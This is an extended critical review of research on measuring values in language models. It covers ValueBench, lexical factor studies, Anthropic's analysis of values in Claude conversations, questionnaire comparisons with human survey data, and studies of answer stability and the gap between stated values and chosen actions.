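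To compare two populations through their arguments, researchers would need a representative sample of people from each, writing their own opinions on the same topics in the same setting, and annotators who apply the same standard to both groups. These datasets fall far short of those conditions, which they were not designed to meet. An easier check is possible because Kiesel and colleagues linked 41 of their 54 values to the World Values Survey. They suggest comparing the values in regional texts with the survey's answers, but they did not do so. If the two differed on what people in a country care about most, the survey would usually be the better guide, because its respondents were asked about themselves.

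## ValueBench, a collection of 44 questionnaires for testing language models

Kiesel and colleagues used language models to find values in what people write. Ren and colleagues instead used questionnaires that psychologists had written for people to find out which values language models promote when a user asks for advice. They credit Cheng and Fleischmann's 2010 list as an inspiration, but they didn't merge overlapping values. If two questionnaires both measure achievement, ValueBench has two achievement scores, each with its own items.

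### What the collection contains

The questionnaires come from four domains. Personality questionnaires measure how people behave and what they want for themselves. Questionnaires on "social axioms" measure general beliefs about people, groups and institutions, such as the belief that one person can only gain if another loses. Cognitive questionnaires measure how people perceive their surroundings and anticipate events, including how much they want clear answers. The fourth domain, value theory, contains inventories like Schwartz's and Rokeach's.

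| Domain | Lists | Values listed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality only | 24 | 246 | HEXACO, a questionnaire about six broad traits |
| Value theory only | 9 | 229 | Rokeach Value Survey |
| Personality and value theory | 4 | 62 | Schwartz's 40-item PVQ |
| Cognitive system | 5 | 29 | Need for clear answers |
| Social axioms | 4 | 20 | Belief in a zero-sum game |

These figures, counted from the paper's inventory table, add up to 46 lists and 586 values, while Ren and colleagues report 44 questionnaires and 453 values. Two questionnaires appear in two versions each, which may explain the two extra lists. Ren and colleagues may have reached the lower number of values by removing repeated names, but they don't explain the difference.

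For each item, ValueBench gives a first-person statement, the value it measures, and whether agreeing with the statement counts for that value (1) or against it (−1). It also includes any definitions from the questionnaires and lists which values their authors treated as opposites, such as indulgence and restraint, or as parts of a broader value. In HEXACO, for example, sociability and liveliness are two of the four parts of extraversion.

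The nine lists in the "value theory only" row have no items in ValueBench, so no model gets a score on them. This is presumably because respondents to surveys like Rokeach's react to single words or short phrases, which are hard to turn into a question a user might ask. Ten of Cheng and Fleischmann's twelve sources are in the collection, but only one, the Life Values Inventory, has items. Each model gets about 260 scores, only 36 of which come from questionnaires that Ren and colleagues classify under value theory.

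Most of the other scores are for traits, beliefs or moods, such as talkativeness, belief in fate and anxiety. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a few dimensions describe states and have little to do with values, but say these can still indicate values. For instance, a low score for self-harm suggests that a model values self-preservation. It is harder to say which value talkativeness indicates.

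### From a statement to a score

One of the paper's sample statements is "I dislike unpredictable situations." GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, rewrites it as a question from a confused person seeking advice: "Should I dislike unpredictable situations?" Answering "yes" has to mean the same as agreeing with the statement. The model under test then answers in its own words, using up to 50 words.

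Suppose the model replies that such a dislike is natural, but that getting used to some uncertainty will help. GPT-4 Turbo then rates how far the reply leans towards "yes", from 0 to 10, and might give this one a 3. If agreeing with an item counts against the value, the item's score is 10 minus the rating. For example, if the reply to a second item, about enjoying surprises, were rated 8, it would score 2 for predictability. The model's score for a value is the average over the value's items, which for these two would be 2.5.

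The rewriting changes what some items measure. "I dislike unpredictable situations" describes a feeling, while "Should I dislike unpredictable situations?" is about whether that feeling is a good one to have. This arguably brings the item closer to Kluckhohn's idea of a value, which concerned what people think it proper to want. It also makes the personality questionnaires more relevant, because a model that advises people to be tidy is promoting tidiness, even if it is unclear what being tidy would mean for a language model.

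But some of the rewritten questions are about facts. Another sample statement becomes "Will establishing a consistent routine enable me to enjoy my life?" A model could say yes because it has learned from psychology texts that routines help people, without giving routine any special importance.

The scores are also easy to misread. On a questionnaire for anxiety disorder, the six models that Ren and colleagues tested scored between 2.6 and 3.0. These scores mean that the models mostly lean towards "no" when a user asks about the feelings and symptoms in the questionnaire, not that the models are slightly anxious.

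### What six models recommended

The six models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, two sizes of Llama 2 (from Meta), and Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B (from the French company Mistral). They date from 2023 and early 2024, so the results are mainly of historical interest. On the 40-item PVQ they scored as follows:

| Value | Lowest of the six | Highest of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 9.5 | 10.0 |
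| Universalism | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| Benevolence | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| Security | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Hedonism | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| Conformity | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| Tradition | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| Stimulation | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| Achievement | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Power | 1.3 | 4.0 |

The models' answers were very similar on most of these values. Every model's answers encouraged the beliefs that effort is rewarded and that people and situations are complex, and discouraged fatalism and cynicism. The answers differed more on hedonism, decisiveness and concern with saving face. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 6.1 for belief in a zero-sum game, while none of the others scored above 4.

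Ren and colleagues suggest that the models are similar because the people who rate and write answers for training have similar preferences. Ratings can't be the whole explanation, because the two Mistral models scored much like the others and, according to the paper, had no reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training stage that uses these ratings. They did learn from answers written by people, though. The question format probably matters too, because almost any cautious adviser would tell a stranger to stay safe and not to chase power.

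Many scores are also too close to the top of the scale to be informative. On the Life Values Inventory, GPT-4 Turbo scored a perfect 10 for seven of the 14 values, including achievement, privacy and concern for the environment. Its advice may favour some of these seven over others when they conflict, but asking about one value at a time won't reveal which. Centring the scores, as Schwartz does, wouldn't separate them either, because subtracting the same average from seven tens leaves seven equal scores.

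### One name, several scores

Keeping the questionnaires separate has a real advantage over merging them, because it shows whether scales with the same name give the same result. Often they don't. GPT-4 Turbo's scores include these:

| Name of the scale | Scores in different questionnaires |
|---|---|
| Achievement | 4.2, 5.0, 8.3, 10.0 |
| Creativity | 6.8, 6.9, 10.0 |
| Empathy | 4.3, 8.2, 8.3 |
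| Perfectionism | 2.4, 4.4, 6.0 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 1.5, 4.7 |

The achievement scores are another example of the jingle fallacy. The lowest comes from a personality questionnaire, the 5.0 from the PVQ, and the 10.0 from the Life Values Inventory. Depending on which questionnaire they used, a researcher could conclude that GPT-4 Turbo slightly discourages ambition, is neutral about it, or recommends it without reservation.

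Ren and colleagues describe their results as consistent across questionnaires. Part of their evidence is that all six models score low on both discomfort with ambiguity and Hofstede's scale for uncertainty avoidance. But the same models score between 4.3 and 5.4 on another uncertainty avoidance scale in ValueBench, compared with 1.3 to 3.0 on Hofstede's. Hofstede's scale is also an odd choice, since his dimensions aren't valid measures of a single person or model.

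Overlapping scales also skew overall comparisons. At least seven of the scores are for being organised or liking order, while only one is for privacy. If a researcher calculated how similar two models are across the whole of ValueBench, their views on order would count about seven times as much as their views on privacy. Cheng and Fleischmann's counts of sources had a similar bias towards the topics that inventories happened to cover most. In ValueBench, the bias arises because personality psychologists have measured orderliness many times.

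### Checking the judge

To check GPT-4 Turbo's ratings, Ren and colleagues randomly picked 100 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same item, and GPT-4 Turbo had rated them differently. A master's student in sociology judged which answer in each pair leaned more towards "yes", and agreed with GPT-4 Turbo 80% of the time.

Chance alone would produce agreement on about half of the pairs, so 80% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly .60. That is respectable, but it comes from one student, and the sample is so small that the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 72% to 88%.

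The student only compared pairs of answers to the same question, so the check is evidence that the judge can identify which of two models' answers is more favourable to, say, a steady routine. It doesn't show that a model rated 9 for security and 4 for power recommends security more strongly. The check also left out ties, so nobody tested whether answers with equal ratings were equally favourable.

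GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions, was one of the six models that answered them, and judged the answers, including its own. A model that rates the quality of answers may favour its own style. This is probably a minor problem here, because deciding whether a short answer leans towards yes or no leaves less room for such bias, but using a second judge from another company would have been an easy way to check.

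### Advising a user and describing oneself

Most earlier researchers gave models a questionnaire in its original form and asked them to rate their agreement with each statement. Ren and colleagues object that users rarely ask such questions, and that models often refuse to answer on the grounds that an AI has no such traits. People, including children and patients, do ask language models for advice.

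They also found that a model can disagree with a statement when it rates itself and still advise a user to act on it, or the other way round. They say there is "no evident correlation" between the two kinds of answer, but they don't calculate a correlation. They support the claim with an example, which doesn't show how often the two differ.

Such a mismatch needn't mean that either answer is wrong. A mountaineer may love danger and still tell a stranger to stay on the path. People's advice reflects their own values, but also what they think is good for the person asking and what they would be blamed for if it went badly. An advice score is therefore a good measure of what a model recommends to its users, which is important in itself, but it is doubtful evidence of anything else, such as the model's own values.

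ValueBench's results also can't be compared directly with human results. People who fill in the PVQ describe themselves, while ValueBench rates models' advice about what someone else should be like. To compare them fairly, researchers would have to give people the same requests for advice and have the same judge rate their replies, but Ren and colleagues collected no human replies.

### Whether a model could do the merging

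The second part of ValueBench tests how well models understand values. In one task, models classified pairs of values as related or unrelated. The related pairs came from the hierarchies and opposites in the questionnaires, and the unrelated pairs were random ones that volunteers had checked. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with an F1 of .86, but its score fell to .66 when Ren and colleagues changed the instructions to require it to identify which value was part of the other.

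Doing well on this task doesn't show that a model could take over Cheng and Fleischmann's work of grouping similar values. The task counts opposites as related, so a model that put individualism and collectivism together would be marked correct. Ren and colleagues also left synonyms out of the related pairs, because they found few real ones within any single questionnaire. The task therefore doesn't test whether a model can judge if two terms, such as "autonomy" and "independence", name the same value, which anyone merging lists has to do.

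### Five factors from models' own text

Questionnaires written for people may devote many items to things that hardly matter in a model's answers and miss things that do. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from text that models have written. Its team overlaps with the one behind ValueBench.

Ye and colleagues adapted an old idea from psychology, that if a difference between people matters, their language will have words for it. Psychologists who use this approach collect value words from dictionaries, ask people to rate themselves on each word, and look for groups of words whose ratings rise and fall together. Ye and colleagues studied language models instead of people, and collected the value words from text the models wrote.

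The text included the 11,928 answers that models had given to ValueBench's questions. The rest came from three other collections, including one about safety. A program found values in the text, and these, combined with a ready-made word list from one of the collections, gave 1,183 different names. When names were too similar in spelling or meaning, Ye and colleagues kept the more common one, which left 123.

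To find out which of these go together, they needed many respondents. They used 33 models with 21 different instructions each, which makes 693. One instruction just told the model to be a helpful assistant. The other 20 each told it to answer as an AI that desires something in particular, such as an exciting life or obeying all rules. Every respondent answered 123 requests for advice, and a program scored how far its answers supported each value. A principal component analysis, which looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together, then gave five factors:

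| Factor | Values that contribute most | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | equity, empathy, teamwork | .96 |
| Risk-taking | challenge, boldness, adventure | .92 |
| Rule-following | realism, order, responsibility | .84 |
| Self-competence | confidence, impact, proactivity | .76 |
| Rationality | objectivity, reliance on evidence, logic | .72 |

The alphas are higher than for most of Schwartz's scales, but Ye and colleagues dropped values that didn't fit clearly, which raises alpha. The first factor also has about 40 values, and alpha tends to be high for long scales. This factor includes accuracy, professionalism and hope as well as equity and empathy, so its name describes only part of it.

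The instructions are a bigger problem. Of the 20 used to steer the model, 19 are based on Schwartz's 19 values and one on animal welfare. When a model plays an AI that desires excitement, its answers will favour adventure and play down safety, because that is how people write about such characters. The correlations across the 693 respondents come largely from how models portray Schwartz's values, so it isn't surprising that his circle partly reappears. Risk-taking correlates at .60 with self-direction, −.72 with conformity and −.78 with security, much like his openness-to-conservation dimension. Self-competence correlates at .66 with achievement, and social responsibility at .65 with benevolence.

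Rationality is the exception, since it doesn't reach .50 with any of Schwartz's ten values. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that models differ from people and are typically more rational. A simpler explanation is that Schwartz's list has no value for logic and objectivity. Kiesel and colleagues noticed the same gap when studying arguments written by people, so the gap isn't specific to AI.

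### How the five factors compare with Schwartz's ten values

Ye and colleagues claim that their system fits models' answers better than Schwartz's does, and it does on four of the five measures they report. Its CFI, for example, is .68, compared with .56 for Schwartz's four higher-order groups and .23 for his ten values. On the fifth measure, the RMSEA, it is slightly worse (.12, against .10 and .11). All three fit badly by the usual standards for the CFI and the RMSEA. The comparison also favours the new system, because Ye and colleagues built it from half of the same data and used a program that compares word meanings to assign the 123 values to Schwartz's categories.

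A more practical test was to predict which of two models scores higher on a safety benchmark. Predictions based on the five factors were right 87% of the time, compared with 81% for Schwartz's four groups and 74% for his ten values. The results varied by 9 to 16 percentage points between runs, so it is uncertain whether the five factors predict better than the four groups.

Ye and colleagues also checked whether the 123 values cover what comes up in real conversations between people and models. In a sample of 512 conversations, the program found an average of 47.6 values in each. They present this as proof of wide coverage. But few conversations can involve 48 different values in any useful sense, so the program probably counts very loose connections, and almost any long list of values would pass a test that loose.

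The whole system is in English, and Ye and colleagues note that models may express different values in other languages. They criticize an earlier list, ValueLex, whose makers simply asked models to name the words that represent their values. Ye and colleagues found nothing in it close to achievement, self-direction or hedonism, all of which appear when models answer indirect questions. Their criticism is fair, although 745 of the names they started with came from ValueLex.

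### Values in real conversations

All the answers so far were to questions set by researchers. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) instead looked at what people were already asking Claude. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. They used a model to remove those that were mainly about facts, which left 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced about nine in ten of the answers in the sample.

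To protect users' privacy, no researcher read these conversations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read them and named the values that the AI's side expressed, in one to four words each. It found 3,307 different values. A clustering program grouped similar ones into 266 clusters, then 26, then five, and the researchers edited the names:

| Category | Share of all mentions | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | efficiency, quality, use of resources |
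| Epistemic | 22.2% | knowledge, logic, careful analysis |
| Social | 21.4% | relationships, community, respect |
| Protective | 13.9% | safety, ethics, preventing harm |
| Personal | 11.1% | growth, self-expression, wellbeing |

Huang and colleagues told the program to make five categories, so the number didn't come from the data. With four or six, the same conversations would have produced a different broad picture.

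Huang and colleagues call their list of 3,307 values one of the more comprehensive and contrast it with Schwartz's ten to 19 values. But the list has separate entries for personal, team, patient and learner autonomy, and most researchers would put all four under self-direction. Three quarters of the entries each appear in fewer than one conversation in 2,500. A fair comparison would set Schwartz's ten values against the list's 26 or five groups.

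Huang and colleagues also define a value more loosely than Schwartz does, as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response. In one of their examples, from a public collection of chats with a different model, a user asks for shorter product titles for an online shop. The model shortens them, and the method records helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. Any competent answer would have received these labels. Across the Claude conversations, the most common values were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). These reflect an assistant's job more than its priorities when values conflict. The researchers considered leaving such values out but decided that the account would be incomplete without them.

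When the researchers counted only values that Claude stated outright, the ranking changed completely. Intellectual honesty appeared in 2.6% of conversations and preventing harm in 0.9%. Claude was more likely to state its values when it resisted or redirected a request, so these rarer statements may be a better guide to its priorities.

### How reliable the labels are

Six reviewers checked the method on 80 conversations that users had sent in as feedback, and accepted the AI values it had identified in 98.8% of cases. This is much higher than the agreement between Cheng's coders, but the reviewers had an easier task. They thought of the values they would have named and judged whether the method's labels covered them well, whereas Cheng's coders had to arrive at the same label separately. Huang and colleagues didn't measure how well the reviewers agreed with each other, which they list as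 a limitation. They also recognise that Claude may be inclined to find helpfulness when it reads its own conversations.

The reviewers also had difficulty when the user had asked for text that expresses values. If Claude writes a prayer on request, the method may record religious devotion. Anyone who codes a lobbyist's testimony has the same difficulty, since the lobbyist may be speaking for a client. Claude does refuse some requests, so its agreement to write something is weak evidence of its values.

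Small changes in instructions also had large effects on how often Claude found values expressed by users. It found them in 45% of conversations when the prompt limited it to values that users stated explicitly, and in 64% when a second prompt also allowed values that they strongly implied.

This matters because the paper prints the ten most common AI values next to the ten most common human ones, so readers can easily compare them. Authenticity leads the human list with 3.8%, and helpfulness leads the AI list with 23.4%. But the researchers counted implied values for the AI and only stated ones for the users, out of respect for their privacy. This alone would make the AI seem to express more values than people do. The users also had little reason to express helpfulness, because they were asking for help rather than giving it. Even authenticity may not reflect the users' own values, because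 it came up most often when they wanted marketing copy, fiction or job applications.

### Comparing one Claude model with another

Huang and colleagues can also use this method to compare two models, where they can at least apply the same rules to both. Claude 3 Opus, an older and larger model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, strongly supported users' values in 43.8% of conversations, compared with 27.8% for Sonnet. It strongly resisted them in 9.5%, compared with 3.0% for Sonnet. Huang and colleagues conclude that Opus is more "values-laden".

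People used the two models for different things, however. Many of those who chose Opus wanted academic papers or stories, which give a model more occasion to support or resist a value than computer code does. Huang and colleagues therefore compared similar tasks, using the main sample, mostly Sonnet conversations, to stand in for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Task and response | Main sample (mostly 3.5 Sonnet) | 3 Opus |
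|---|---|---|
| Creative writing: strong support | 40.2% | 58.7% |
| Creative writing: strong resistance | 9.4% | 7.9% |
| Software development: strong support | 12.5% | 10.2% |
| Software development: strong resistance | 0.7% | 0.0% |

They say that the difference persists after this adjustment, but it persists only for support in creative writing. In both creative writing and software development, Opus resisted users slightly less often than the main sample did, and in software development it also gave strong support less often. The Opus sample had only 9,218 conversations across all tasks, so the small gaps may be due to chance. There is no sign in these two tasks that Opus resists users more, so its higher overall rate of resistance could come entirely from what people asked it to do.

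## Comparing AI systems' questionnaire answers with people's

ValueBench has no human scores for comparison. Other researchers give language models the questionnaires that people fill in, which allows a more direct comparison. Large human samples already exist for Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire and the World Values Survey, so a researcher only has to collect a model's answers and measure how much they differ from people's.

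### From answers to a distance

Most of these studies follow roughly the same steps:

1. Choose a questionnaire that people have already answered.
2. Give the model each item and the answer scale, usually with an instruction to reply only with a number.
3. Repeat this with different wordings and with the answer options in a different order, since either can affect the reply.
4. Average the replies and calculate a score for each value, as for a person.
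5. Calculate the distance between the model's scores and the average scores of a human sample, for example by adding up the differences.

The result can depend on whether the researcher centres the scores. Suppose a model and the people of two countries rate three values on the PVQ's six-point scale:

| | Benevolence | Security | Power | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, raw | 6 | 4 | 2 | |
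| Country A, raw | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Country B, raw | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |
| Model, centred | +2 | 0 | −2 | |
| Country A, centred | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Country B, centred | +1 | 0 | −1 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |

The model's raw ratings are closer to country B's, but its centred scores match country A's exactly, because people in country A have the same priorities and rate everything a point lower. Centring is usually better for comparing priorities, since some models rate nearly everything higher than other models do.

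Some country will always be nearest to the model, even if the model is unlike all of them. A claim that a model resembles Sweden, for example, therefore needs to compare the model's distance from Sweden with the typical distance between countries.

### Early comparisons

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) summarises several earlier studies of this kind. Arora and colleagues found that models reproduced some differences between cultures, but that the models' answers correlated only weakly with people's survey answers. Tao and colleagues found that, on Inglehart's two dimensions, GPT models consistently leaned towards self-expression rather than survival values, but varied a lot between traditional and secular values.

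In *ValueCompass*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) collected new human answers instead of relying on an existing survey. They used Schwartz's 56 items in 28 contexts, each pairing one of seven countries with one of four situations in which an AI system assists someone, such as healthcare. Five models each answered eight versions of every question. The human sample was 112 people, only four per context.

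They scored the match with F1, and DeepSeek-R1 had the best average, .529. Their F1 is based only on the values that people or the model rejected, so it can be low even when the two agree on most values. If people reject four of the 56 values, and a model rejects the same four plus eight more, the two agree on 48 values (86%), but F1 is only .50. The low scores for India (.24 to .35) may therefore be partly due to the Indian participants rejecting very few values.

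Shen and colleagues asked people which values AI assistants should uphold, not what the people's own values were. In the sample prompt for models, they asked how strongly the model agrees with each value, supposing it comes from a given country. One of the main findings is that people often endorsed national security while models largely rejected it. This may reflect the difference between the questions as much as a difference in values.

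### Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the 40-item PVQ to Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT 4o and DeepSeek R1. Segerer expected DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to score higher on self-transcendence and lower on self-enhancement than the two American models, in line with a collectivist culture.

Segerer's regression estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a higher rating. It gives each model its own overall rating level, which has a similar effect to centring.

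| Comparison | Odds multiplied by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence items, compared with openness items | 3.5 | 2.0 to 6.7 |
| Self-enhancement items, compared with openness items | 0.6 | 0.3 to 1.1 |
| ChatGPT, compared with Gemini | 1.6 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| DeepSeek's additional effect on self-transcendence | 1.4 | 0.5 to 4.1 |
| DeepSeek's additional effect on self-enhancement | 0.12 | 0.005 to 0.91 |

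All three models ranked self-transcendence first, and DeepSeek did not stand out from the others on it. DeepSeek rated power and achievement lower than the others did, but the interval for this difference is so wide that the true effect could be anywhere from slight to very large. Segerer does not report how many times each model answered.

The study has no human sample, so it can't show that DeepSeek's answers resemble those of Chinese people. People in most countries rank power near the bottom of their values, so a low score for it from DeepSeek is weak evidence of Chinese influence.

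DeepSeek's explanations suggest a simpler cause. It gave items about ambition low ratings on the grounds that, as an AI, it has no "personal goals, ambitions, or the desire to impress others". Gemini gave a similar explanation, but chose "a little like me" on the grounds that its developers evaluate its performance. Segerer acknowledges that DeepSeek may be avoiding the claim that it has ambitions, rather than rejecting ambition. If so, the largest difference in the study comes from how the chatbots interpreted the words "like you".

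### A comparison with 95,000 people

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, made a much larger comparison with newer models. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, and converted the answers into scores for Schwartz's ten values. They did the same with the answers of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey from 2017 to 2022. The average distance between people on these scores was .527. Some of the models' distances from the average person were:

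| Model | Distance from the average person |
|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 | .536 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .608 |
| DeepSeek Chat | .920 |
| GPT-5 | .974 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 |

On another measure of distance, most models were further from their nearest country than any two countries were from each other, so naming the nearest country for these models would be misleading.

It is much less clear what the models value more than people do. Zhang and colleagues list stimulation as the top value for GPT-5 and most other GPT models. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of earlier studies, reports that models lean towards universalism, benevolence, conformity and security. This is nearly the reverse, since conformity and security are opposite stimulation on Schwartz's circle.

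The conversion from World Values Survey questions to Schwartz's values may explain the conflict. Zhang and colleagues' table ranks power second among the average person's values, whereas Schwartz and Bardi found it near the bottom almost everywhere. The table also contradicts the text in places. For example, the text describes the largest group of people as high in stimulation and self-direction, but the table lists that group's top three values as power, universalism and conformity. The finding that models differ from people is probably more reliable than any finding about which values they differ on.

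Rating style may also account for part of the distance. Zhang and colleagues describe a group making up about a quarter of the sample as subdued on all ten values. Scores centred on each person's own average can't all be low, so these people seem more like cautious raters than people with particular priorities.

### Values in generated images

De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation*, studied how image generators depict values. They expanded Schwartz's 56 items to 70 by adding related words such as "generous". For each item they wrote a positive and a negative prompt, such as "a successful person" and "an unsuccessful person", which made 140 prompts. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image each made 50 images per prompt, or 28,000 in total.

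A vision model described every image, and a clustering program sorted the descriptions into 121 types of scene, which De Rosa Palmini and colleagues grouped into 56 situations, such as office work. They then calculated the effective number of situations for each value:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Here each p is the share of images that show one situation. If half the images show an office and half a stage, N is 2. If 90% show an office and 10% a stage, N falls to about 1.2 because the stage adds little to it.

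The images showed an average of 3.5 situations. Among Schwartz's ten values, benevolence had the most variety (4.65) and achievement the least (2.34). Of the images for "successful", 62.8% showed a man in a suit sitting at a desk in an office. Most of the people shown as creative, ambitious or successful were men, while women appeared more often in images of pleasure and enjoying life.

The researchers used human data only as an extra check. In an earlier cross-cultural study, people had listed typical situations in which they considered these values important. Their lists gave an effective number of 15.2, compared with 3.46 for the models. The direction of this difference is believable, but the comparison is uneven because many people contributed to the lists, while each model had to draw a single scene of "a successful person" every time.

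These numbers don't measure value priorities. If a model always draws success as office work, that narrow picture could be harmful in advertising or schoolbooks, but it doesn't show whether the model would put success ahead of kindness.

### Whether the answers are stable

Under Schwartz's definition, values apply across situations and guide what people do. For a model's questionnaire score to count as a value in this sense, the model's answers should stay roughly the same when only the presentation changes, and its choices should fit the values expressed in those answers. Researchers also check whether a model's values are compatible or conflict in the same pattern as people's, but this seems less essential because a system could have coherent values arranged differently.

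Khan and colleagues tested how stable the models' answers were by giving 180 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew Research surveys to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They kept the questions the same but reversed the order of the answer options, and asked for either the number of an option or its text.

The standard deviation between 15 countries' answers was .114 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of a point on the original four-point scale. The changes in presentation often moved a model's answers by more than this. A researcher could therefore change which country a model seems to resemble just by reversing the order of the options.

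The models' answers to indirect questions were unstable too. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite job application letters so that each pair expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and asked the models which they preferred. Asking for reasons before the rating greatly changed preferences about long-term orientation (.77 on a scale from −1 to 1) but barely changed preferences about power distance (.015).

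Mazeika and colleagues claimed that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality, after making it choose between saving people in one country and people in another. When Khan and colleagues offered a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the middle in every comparison. When they removed the middle option, it again favoured some countries.

I don't think this settles what GPT-4o prefers. A manager who says he has no preference between male and female applicants may still favour men whenever he has to choose. But Khan and colleagues are right that a result which disappears when the model can decline to choose needs more careful wording than "values some lives more".

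People's survey answers also change with how the questions are presented, and Khan and colleagues chose several of their variations for that reason. Their study shows that models' answers are often too unstable to place a model among countries, but not how much less stable models are than people, because they didn't give people the same variations. They say that models' answers may be stable in narrower circumstances and that their results don't make such evaluations fundamentally invalid.

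Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that a model's answers vary around a stable centre, which they call the model's values, and that this centre resists correction. Averaging over many prompts does give a steadier score than using one. But their results count against the claim that the centre resists correction. When they tried to shift ten values in each of two small models, they judged an ordinary prompt to be enough in 13 of the 20 cases.

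### One system sampled many times

A model's repeated answers also aren't equivalent to the answers of a population, because both Schwartz's circle and the tests of measurement invariance depend on differences between people.

When researchers sample a model repeatedly, all the answers come from one system, so the variation among them is not variation between people. The model's "temperature" setting controls how much chance affects its choice of words. At a temperature of 0, it gives nearly the same answers every time, leaving little variation to analyse. At higher temperatures, some of the variation is due to chance, and if the prompts differ, the rest depends on which prompts the researcher chose.

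Zhang and colleagues also found that about half of the models in their main table varied less in their answers than the people of any country, which they take as a sign that models are more uniform than human populations. But one person who answered the survey hundreds of times would probably also vary less than a whole country. It would be fairer to compare a model's repeated answers with one person's repeated answers.

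Researchers can also make a model's answers vary more or less by choosing different scenarios. Zhang and colleagues used 625 scenarios that differed in things like economic pressure and social hierarchy. The models' answers would presumably have varied less with milder scenarios. The people in the World Values Survey answered without any scenarios.

Treating each model as one respondent would help a little, because models differ. But successive versions from one company often share much of their training, and different companies train on much of the same text. A sample of 106 models therefore contains much less independent information than a sample of 106 people.

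Some items also make little sense for a language model. Schwartz's questionnaires include items on wealth, health and religious practice, and a model may rate these low only because it has no income, body or congregation. In the terms used for comparing countries, those items would then have a lower intercept for models than for people. Centring can't correct this, because the shift affects only some values. The usual test for such shifts requires a population of respondents, which a single model can't provide.

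### Whether the values form a circle

In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) tried to create a population by giving models different identities. They gave the 57-item PVQ-RR to GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models, 300 times with each kind of prompt and at two temperatures. They compared the models' answers with those Schwartz and Cieciuch had collected from people in 49 cultural groups.

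They centred the scores, ranked the 19 values and compared the ranking with people's. The two rankings correlated at more than .80 for many combinations of model and prompt, but GPT-4's ranking was very different when it answered without an identity.

They also mapped the 19 values as Schwartz does and rotated the map to fit the human one as closely as possible. They then added up the squared distances between matching points, so a perfect match would score 0.

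| Instruction to the model | Best match | Worst match |
|---|---|---|
| Just answer the questionnaire | .42 | .92 |
| Answer as a person with a given age, gender, job and hobby | .15 | .75 |
| Answer as a person with a given name and title | .12 | .71 |
| Answer as a character the model has made up | .22 | .58 |
| Answer as a person who holds a given value | .10 | .23 |

Rozen and colleagues conclude from the results for models given no identity that models can't be treated as individuals with coherent priorities. This goes a little too far, because the human circle appears when researchers compare different people, and there is no reason to expect it in one respondent's repeated answers. One person who kept filling in the questionnaire might also fail the test. Rozen and colleagues also observed that models sometimes answered questions about the same value inconsistently, which is better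 evidence for their conclusion.

The last row of the table is impressive but easy to overinterpret. Each instruction named only one value, such as obeying all rules and laws, yet the models also gave high ratings to neighbouring values and low ratings to those on the opposite side of Schwartz's circle. The ratings fell and rose around the circle roughly like a sine wave. The models have therefore learned how people with a particular priority tend to answer. But the 19 instructions were spread evenly around the circle, so a model that followed them well would almost inevitably reproduce it. Ye and colleagues had a similar problem when they based most of their instructions on Schwartz's values.

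The results for names are more surprising, because a name doesn't state a value. One of the Gemma models scored .12 with names alone, almost as good as its score with values. But with the same kind of prompt, Gemini Pro scored a much worse .71 at one temperature. A poor match to the circle isn't conclusive, since Steinmetz and colleagues found that some large human samples don't fit it either.

### Stated values and chosen actions

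Even a stable and well-structured set of answers could be unrelated to what a model does. Shen, Clark and Mitra, who had all worked on ValueCompass, tested this in *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) by comparing two kinds of answer. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work and religion, to make 132 scenarios. In each scenario, a model stated whether it agreed with each of Schwartz's 56 values and separately chose between an action expressing that value and one rejecting it. Another program had written the 14,784 actions. Seven models each answered eight versions of both questions.

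The models' statements disagreed with their choices in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 cases. Shen and colleagues call this gap substantial and mostly report it as an F1 score, which ranged from .18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to .56 for GPT-4o-mini. As in ValueCompass, F1 counts only the rejections. The models accepted most values, and the researchers acknowledge that this imbalance lowers the scores.

Cohen's kappa can be estimated from the reported figures and is easier to interpret. It is about .47 for GPT-4o-mini, which is moderate agreement, and about .14 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is barely better than chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected about a fifth of the values when asked directly, but then chose the action that expressed the value about 97% of the time. It may have preferred whichever action sounded more positive.

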